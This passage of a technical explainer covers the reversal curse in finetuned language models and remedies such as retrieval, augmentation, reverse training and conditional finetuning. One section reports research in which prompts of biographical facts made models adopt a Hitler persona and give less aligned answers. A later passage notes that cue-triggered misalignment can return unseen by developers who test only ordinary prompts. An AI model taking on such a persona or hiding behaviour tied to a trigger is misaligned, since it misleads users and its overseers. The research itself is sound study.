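In one test, small transformers were trained from scratch on 20,000 facts and the reversals of 19,800 of them. The models could recall the forward facts and reverse a fact in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. Thousands of examples of reversal hadn't taught them to reverse a fact held in their weights. Similarly, the both-order group didn't help GPT-3.

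A second test used 4,096 codebooks, each mapping 40 input symbols to output symbols. The models could recite a codebook and could encode a message with the codebook in the prompt. Without it, they failed on symbols that they had seen in the codebook's definition but never in a coded message.

Lampinen and colleagues then added oracle retrieval, which means they put a document with the needed information into the prompt, usually among irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The models then did very well on the missing reversals and unused symbols. Adding only irrelevant documents did not have this effect, and neither did training on more text.

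"Oracle" means that the experimenters chose the right document themselves. Finding it can be difficult in practice, but it should be easy for the celebrities, since an ordinary text search for "A Journey Through Time" would return the sentence with Barrington's name, whether the name or the title came first.

Retrieval worked well only if the model had practised using its context. In the reversal test, an eighth of the training sequences contained a fact and its reversal together. Without those sequences, the model scored only about 12% on the missing reversals, even with retrieval, and a similar change reduced its score on the codebooks to about 6%. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora et al., 2026) reports a related result for a two-layer model. The model had learned facts from running text but could not complete lists of the form "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum,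 Italy. Parthenon," until it was finetuned on such lists. It could then also complete them for subjects that were not in the finetuning lists. Gemini presumably learned both to use its context and to complete such lists in its original training.

The study also repeated the test with nonsense categories, now with 64 options per question. When related things shared many properties, even the model without retrieval did fairly well on reversals. When the options came from the same branch of the hierarchy, so that these associations no longer revealed the answer, both models did worse and retrieval made a clearer difference.

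A model can also put facts into the context itself by writing down what it recalls from its weights. In one reasoning trace from Chaudhry and colleagues, the question describes a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model goes through 22 other people, recalling what each did, before it reaches Dominic Mullins and recognises the description. Each recall runs in the trained direction, from name to description, and the model compares that description with the question in its context. This method fails if the model never produces the right name or recalls the wrong description for it.

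### Stored bits and lost bits

Chlon and Huang offer a way to compare the two methods on one scale. They measure the gain from some data as the number of bits by which it lowers the loss on a new question, and prove that on average

gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The bits stored are the information about the answer in the model's memory, whether that memory is its context or its weights. Prior repair is what the model gains by learning which answers are common, and even a context with no information about the particular question can provide it. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best possible prediction from the information in memory.

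In the toy village, if the four names are fixed and only the villagers' jobs are random, the 18 bits saved by learning the names are prior repair. The remaining two bits are the most that a memory can store about the answer. The table applies the formula to four imaginary models, all tested on a reworded question.

| Model | Bits stored | Prior repair | Decoding loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
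| Knows the names but holds nothing about the jobs | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Holds the pairs but can't use them here | 2 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Uses the facts in its prompt perfectly | 2 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Holds the pairs but gives the right name a probability of 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 10 |

The last row is closest to Gemini after finetuning, whose preference for trained names costs it more than ignorance would.

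Chlon and Huang argue that precise finetuning of all the weights generally preserves the information in the training data. On their definition, Gemini's failure is therefore mostly decoding loss. But this is a weak sense of preserving information, since an encrypted message also preserves its text. The first two rows of the table have the same gain, so measuring the gain can't show whether a usable link from description to name exists.

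According to the theory, if the facts fit in the prompt and the model keeps all of them, finetuning can beat the prompt by at most the prompt's decoding loss. In the celebrity test this loss was probably small, so finetuning had little to add. Finetuning can do better when there is more data than the prompt can hold. A small transformer that could read only its last eight examples did worse than finetuning once there were 128 examples to learn from.

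Finetuning can do better than prompting even when all the material fits in the prompt. GPT-2 finetuned on four passages of Shakespeare predicted new passages better than GPT-2 with the same four passages in its prompt, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. Chlon and Huang attribute this to finetuning repairing the model's prior, which prompting failed to do. Learning how Shakespeare usually writes means learning common completions, which finetuning is good at.

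They also define a transfer ratio, the number of bits gained on a new question for each bit removed from the loss on the training data:

r = (g_Q · g_D) / (g_D · g_D)

Here g_Q and g_D are the directions in which the weights would move to improve the model's performance on the new question and on the training data. Chlon and Huang give a fact and its reversal as an example of perpendicular directions, where r starts at zero, though they don't measure this. A negative ratio means training makes the new question harder. That could happen with Barrington if training on the other names lowers the probability of hers.

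### Context can spread too

A prompt can still have broad effects. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled prompts with harmless questions and answers that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. They asked the model for its name and other personal details, and separately asked unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler about half the time with six facts in the prompt, and nearly always with 15. Another model scored how acceptable its answers were, as a measure of alignment. This score fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. No training was involved, and the facts contained no political or moral views.

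Berczi and colleagues propose that prompts and finetuning act on a single scale:

log-odds of a persona = starting value + shift from finetuning + shift from the prompt

They tested this by finetuning GPT-4.1 on the same kind of facts and then putting ordinary AI answers in the prompt. After two passes through the data, when the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, these answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, when it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, they recovered 14%. The drop can be explained if the effects of finetuning and the prompt add in log-odds. A probability of 71% is a log-odds of 0.9, and 99% is 4.6, so the same answers had to move the model much further after five passes.

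Addition doesn't explain everything, however. After one or two passes of finetuning, the first four to eight ordinary answers made the model more likely to call itself Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format acted as a cue because it resembled the finetuning data.

An earlier study had produced broad changes by finetuning on German city names, Israeli dishes and bird names, but putting up to 90 such examples in a prompt produced almost no change. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only move a model towards a character it has already learned well.

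This spread also differs in kind from Gemini's. A prompt full of first-person answers about Hitler's life is good evidence about who is supposed to be speaking, so a model that stays in character is arguably following the prompt, whereas Gemini's preferred names contradict the description in its prompt. The persona also disappears when the prompt is removed, while the effects of finetuning remain.

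### A difference of kind or of degree?

For broad tendencies, such as a persona or a style, finetuning and prompting seem to differ only in degree. Both shift what the model is likely to produce, and each can partly cancel the other's effect.

For particular facts, the prompt's advantage also varies. It shrinks with nonsense words, small models and long chains of inference, and finetuning does better when other facts point to the answer. But the two methods still give the model different information. The prompt contains the whole sentence, so once the model knows the question, it can start from any word in the sentence to find the answer. Ordinary finetuning keeps what helped predict each next token, and the description never helped predict Barrington's name.

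That limit comes more from the training task than from the weights. After Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma to recover hidden names from their descriptions, it could answer many of the reverse questions.

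## What makes a finetuned model depend on the prompt again?

A finetuned model picks the wrong celebrity when a trained name's higher baseline outweighs what the description adds to the right name. A remedy can strengthen the link between the description and the right name, stop the trained names from becoming likely after every prompt, or let their baseline rise only when the prompt contains a particular cue.

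### Writing out the missing facts

The most direct remedy is augmentation, which adds rephrased or reversed versions of the training text, or statements inferred from it, to the training set. Lampinen and colleagues have a language model write these additions, because models reverse facts well when the facts are in the prompt.

The model receives two kinds of prompt, local and global. The local prompt contains one sentence, an instruction to derive what follows from it alone, and worked examples, such as turning "Engineering is simpler than science" into "Science is more complex than engineering". The global prompt contains the whole training set and an instruction to derive the consequences of one document in light of the rest, so the model can combine facts. Because each document needs its own global prompt, the compute required grows roughly with the square of the dataset's size.

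After finetuning on the augmented data, Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well on the celebrity test as it had with the facts in its prompt, and on the nonsense categories it often did better. Augmentation even helped with reworded questions that kept the trained order, but held-out categories remained hard.

Lampinen and colleagues also split documents into single sentences and trained on each one separately. When a document states a fact in several ways, the first statement makes the others easy to predict, so the model learns little from them. Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 1% on its own, but 90% just after another sentence has stated the same fact. The loss on the name falls from 6.6 bits to about 0.15 bits, leaving almost nothing to learn from. Splitting consistently improved results when the data was augmented. Without augmentation, it sometimes made them worse, perhaps because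 there was less repetition to remove and the model lost useful context.

Augmentation trains the model to produce Daphne Barrington's name after descriptions, as it was already trained to do with the other names. If this only made her name as likely as the others, Gemini would score about 25%, so most of the improvement must come from links between particular descriptions and names. But the added text probably includes sentences like "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington". If so, the test question rewords a training sentence in its trained order, and even GPT-3 could usually complete questions like that. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model can reverse a fact by itself.

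### Facts that nobody augmented

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether augmentation also helps with facts that weren't augmented. They finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest model in any of these experiments, on two separate hierarchies of categories and augmented only the first. In the first hierarchy, augmentation improved performance on strict reversals, which the model can't work out from other trained facts. The researchers think this was mostly because the added text contained the test questions. In the second, augmentation gave no measurable improvement over ordinary finetuning, because the model had learned the added sentences without learning to reverse facts in general.

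Chaudhry and colleagues instead train Gemini to reason before it answers. They give a separate model the right answer and have it write examples of reasoning that recall relevant facts and check them. They discard any examples that reach a wrong answer, finetune Gemini on the rest, and then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

This training used no questions about the second hierarchy, yet Gemini did about as well there as on the first. On syllogisms from the first hierarchy, it came close to a model with all the facts in its prompt. On strict reversals from the second, it still beat the augmented model, although it often made mistakes when checking its guesses. But the model has to write out its reasoning every time it answers.

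In preliminary tests with their invented mathematical procedure, Lampinen and colleagues found a hint that writing before answering matters. They added a sentence to each training completion that identified the type of expression. With eight training examples, this helped when the sentence came before the answer but not when it came after. The benefit therefore probably came more from having the sentence available while answering than from training on its content.

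### Predicting a name from the words after it

Other remedies use the original sentences but change what the model has to predict. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse. They try four kinds of reversal:

- **Tokens:** reverse the order of all the tokens.
- **Words:** reverse the order of the words, so "Daphne Barrington directed films" becomes "films directed Barrington Daphne".
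- **Names kept whole:** reverse the words but keep each name in its usual order, giving "films directed Daphne Barrington".
- **Random segments:** cut the text into chunks of random length and reverse the order of the chunks.

The model still processes text from left to right, but in the reversed copy it has to predict the name from the description. Reversing single tokens or words improved the celebrity scores by only two or three percentage points, because it trained the model to write the names backwards. The other two methods worked much better.

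One can also keep the sentence in order and hide the name. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GLM, which can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. They finetuned it both ways on the same celebrity data, so the comparison between training tasks is unusually clean.

They also adapted Llama to fill in blanks by letting each token attend to later tokens during finetuning. Llama had not been trained to attend to later tokens, so they adjusted the position encoding to make a later token look like an earlier one at the same distance. At test time, each token attends only to earlier ones, as usual. Coda-Forno and colleagues avoid changing the attention by putting a copy of each sentence, with gaps, before the full sentence.

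The table shows how often each model wrote the right name-first person's name when given the description.

| Method | Model | Ordinary finetuning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal with names kept whole (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| Reversal of random segments (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Filling in blanks (Lv and colleagues) | GLM-2B | 0.0% | 88.0% |
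| Filling in blanks (Lv and colleagues) | GLM-10B | 0.0% | 74.0% |
| Filling in blanks with adapted attention (Lv and colleagues) | Llama | 0% | About 70% |
| Gapped copy first (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Gemma-3 4B | Near zero | 45.0% |

The scores aren't strictly comparable. Golovneva and colleagues, for example, accept the right name anywhere in the first 64 tokens of the answer. But a model that guessed at random among the 30 name-first people would be right about 3% of the time, so all these methods must have created links between descriptions and names.

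Those links can be very narrow. In another experiment, Golovneva and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's full name. After training with random segments, the model gave the right full name 99.8% of the time when the question listed all six facts about the person, but 0.0% of the time when it listed only the birth date. The researchers explain that the name comes near the end of a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from all the facts together.

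When asked for just the last name, the same model was right only 1.1% of the time, even with all six facts. It apparently had to write the first name before it could produce the last. The training seems to have taught the model a new completion for a particular kind of prompt, but not how to use the facts flexibly.

Reverse training doubles the amount of text to process. Golovneva and colleagues measured its effect on general ability by training 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch. A model trained on one trillion tokens in both directions, using random segments, averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks. An ordinary model scored 47.5% after training on the same text once and 49.4% after training on twice as much text. Reverse training therefore does little harm to general ability when text is scarce, but when more ordinary text is available, training on that is slightly better for these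 benchmarks.

### Linking each name to itself

The methods above all train the model to predict the tested name from its description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* tries to avoid this by adding sentences that seem to contain no new information. For each couple, the model learns three question-and-answer pairs:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" → Bob
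- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" → Alice
- "The name of Bob is?" → Bob

The first pair appears six times for each appearance of the others. The test question is "The wife of Bob is?"

In the paper's explanation, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" are two subjects with the same name. The model learns that the first subject's wife is Alice and has to apply this to the second. In the one-layer model, this fills the block of the matrix that otherwise contains only zeros.

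Llama-3.2-1B answered about half of the test questions correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary finetuning. All 100 wives were targets equally often after "The wife of", so a higher baseline for some of them can't explain the result. No training example gave Bob's name and asked for his wife. Of these remedies, this one therefore provides the best evidence that a model can produce a reversed fact it was never trained to produce. However, "Alice's husband" may lead the model to represent Bob internally, and the second kind of example would then give it some training on the missing step.

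The method is also fragile. Replacing the second question with "The name of Alice is?" eliminated the benefit. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only about 10% when they were three tokens long. It also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training:

| Weight decay | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 12% |
| 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 55% |
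| 0.45 | 33% |

The main experiments use the setting with the highest test accuracy, so their results are probably somewhat optimistic. The method might work less well on the celebrities, whose full names are often longer and descriptions much longer.

### Keeping a completion from spreading

Sun and colleagues try to reduce priming, the spread of a newly trained word to unrelated prompts. Surprising words spread furthest, so their "stepping-stone" method rewrites a text to make the word less surprising. For a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion, the rewritten version mentions their usual yellow, then a bright red-orange, and then vermilion.

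Sun and colleagues tried this on the texts that caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b, and the models still learned the original texts. Some of this drop may have occurred because the texts were chosen for their extreme scores, which tend to fall when measured again. But the method worked better than rewording the same texts or adding their consequences, so the intermediate words probably matter.

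Their other method changes the weights after training. They finetune the model for 20 steps, find the 8% of weight changes that are largest, and undo them:

new weights = old weights + (changes × mask)

The mask is 0 for the largest changes and 1 for the rest. Undoing the largest changes in PaLM-2 reduced the median priming score by 96% and left memorisation largely intact. The model was also no worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Undoing only the top 4% of changes in PaLM-2 had little effect.

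Other researchers had shown that the largest weight changes are often enough to preserve what a model learns from finetuning. When Sun and colleagues kept only the top 15% of changes, both memorisation and priming survived. They found by accident that keeping the next 15% instead reduced priming. They don't know why the largest changes contribute so much to priming.

Because the priming score is a ratio of probabilities, a 96% fall is a 25-fold reduction, or about 3.2 nats. In the made-up celebrity example, an equal reduction would shrink the trained names' lead over Barrington's from 5 nats to 1.8. If her description adds 4 nats to her name, it would then win, with about 75% of the probability among the four names. If the description adds nothing, her name would still trail by 1.8 nats, and in that case even removing the whole lead would only bring the score up to chance. These methods therefore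 help only if the model has already learned to link the description to the name.

### Imitating a model that has the fact in its prompt

Limiting the size of weight changes is a simpler way to control the spread, but it also weakens the edit itself. Zhang and colleagues found that a limit on GPT-J's weight changes reduced the average probability of the new answer on questions about the same relation from 56.46% to 1.40%. But on reworded versions of the edited question, the share of cases where the new answer was more likely than the old one also fell, from 97.73% to 45.44%.

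Augmenting the training data can help or hurt, depending on what is added. When Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases of the edited fact, the trained answer spread to more prompts, probably because the model learned to give it after more wordings. Adding different facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft is headquartered, reduced the spread. The subject then no longer determines the answer, so the model has to use the rest of the question.

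Their own method, Learn the Inference, starts from the observation that models use facts more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the unedited model a prompt containing the new fact and record its internal state at the subject, along with its predictions for the next token. They then look for an edit that makes the model behave similarly without the fact in its prompt. The edit minimises a weighted sum:

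loss = λ × (difference in state at the subject) + β × (difference in predictions) − α × log p(edit target)

The last term makes sure the model learns the new answer. The other two penalise learning it in ways that differ from how a model would use the same fact in a prompt.

The table shows results for GPT-J edited with ROME, which changes what one layer retrieves for a subject. The last three columns give the share of questions on which the right answer was more likely than the edit target.

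| Test | Target's probability, ROME | Target's probability, with Learn the Inference | Right answer ahead, unedited | Right answer ahead, ROME | Right answer ahead, with Learn the Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop question | 41.03% | 11.12% | 94.16% | 34.91% | 69.83% |
| Same subject | 54.15% | 10.18% | 80.35% | 6.77% | 28.38% |
| Distracting prefix | 26.13% | 8.93% | 64.81% | 32.57% | 49.73% |
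| Same relation | 2.51% | 0.73% | 84.28% | 79.64% | 81.86% |

The edit still worked almost as well on reworded versions of the question. The new answer was more likely than the old one 96.27% of the time, compared with 99.27% for ROME alone. The new answer therefore depends more on the question than it did under ROME alone, because it became much less likely where it was wrong and stayed likely where it was right.

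But the edited model didn't get better at combining the new fact with others. On multi-hop questions, the average probability of the right answer fell slightly, from 17.96% to 17.17%. The improvement came from making the edit target less likely. On questions about the same subject, the target was still more likely than the right answer most of the time.

### Tying the shift to a cue

Finetuning on specialised text makes a model more likely to write about that speciality in general. In *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) try to prevent this with conditional finetuning, which puts the same piece of text before every training document and excludes that text from the loss.

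Suppose all the documents xᵢ share a property c, such as being about medicine. Their average log-probability splits into two parts:

average log p(xᵢ) = average log p(xᵢ|c) + log p(c)

Raising log p(c), the log-probability that the text is medical, improves the model's predictions for every finetuning document at once, so the model can easily learn to expect medicine everywhere. If the prompt already states that the text is medical, the model only has to learn to predict what a medical document will say.

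Zhang, Li and Wu finetuned Llama 2 on 18 medical textbooks, both in the ordinary way and with the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook" before each document, which they call conditional finetuning. They then tested both models without that sentence. Ordinary finetuning made the model much more likely to complete "The text is about" with a medical topic, while conditional finetuning hardly changed the probabilities of different topics.

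The model still learned medicine from conditional finetuning. Ordinary finetuning on 13 of the textbooks, one after another, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on quiz questions from 53.5% to 60.3%. Conditional finetuning raised it to between 60.1% and 60.7%, depending on the added text. These quizzes didn't include the added text either, so the knowledge carried over to ordinary prompts even though the preference for medical topics mostly didn't.

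The added text doesn't have to mean anything. A random string of letters and digits worked about as well as the sentence about textbooks. In one example, the string made the word "CPU" more likely than "bone" before finetuning, and had the opposite effect afterwards. This complicates the earlier explanation of why GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers mainly when its prompt contained the instruction from training. The instruction's meaning may have mattered, but a model can also come to depend on a cue with no relevant meaning. This may be because any distinctive text changes the hidden states, so what the model learns with that text in the prompt carries over less to prompts without it.

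A trained preference returns when its cue appears in the prompt again. Zhang, Li and Wu suggest that this caused problems when they trained on several textbooks in a row. If the texts added as cues are too similar, the cue for a new textbook brings back the preference for an earlier one, which the model then has to unlearn. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, even partial reminders of the training data can bring back bad behaviour. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts could easily miss this.

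For the celebrities, a cue might keep the trained names from becoming so likely in ordinary prompts. It would not link Barrington's description to her name, so the score would again probably be near chance at best. It's also uncertain whether the method would work as well for a list of names as for the general topic of a text.

### A test with matched names

If all the wrong options came from the name-first group, they would match the right name in exposure. But after a remedy, a high score on that test could still come from the added completions alone. To check for this, one could divide the name-first people into two halves. For the first half, the added training text would state the tested fact with the description before the name. For the second half, it would put a different description before the name, such as "The beekeeper who lives in Leeds is Daphne Barrington". All the names would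 then follow descriptions equally often, but the model would practice the tested fact in that order only for the first half. Each question would take its wrong options from the same half as the right name, and the prompt would not list them.

Three idealised remedies would give different results:

| What the remedy does | Tested fact reversed in training | Different fact reversed in training |
|---|---|---|
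| Evens out the baselines | 25% | 25% |
| Adds the trained links | Near 100% | 25% |
| Teaches the model to find names from descriptions | Near 100% | Near 100% |

With 30 people in each half, a model that guessed would score 40% or more about 5% of the time. With 100, it would score 33% or more about as often, so the test should use more people than the original dataset has.

Augmentation would probably behave like the second row, since training on some reversed facts didn't help GPT-3 or Gemini reverse others. Golovneva and colleagues found the same in a small model trained from scratch on artificial names. Half of the facts appeared in both orders, but with ordinary training the model scored 0% on the reversals of the other half.

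Identity-bridge data would be the most interesting remedy to test this way, because models trained on it have already given answers they were not directly trained to give. One could apply it to the second half of the celebrities without ever training the model to answer the description of Barrington's film with her name.
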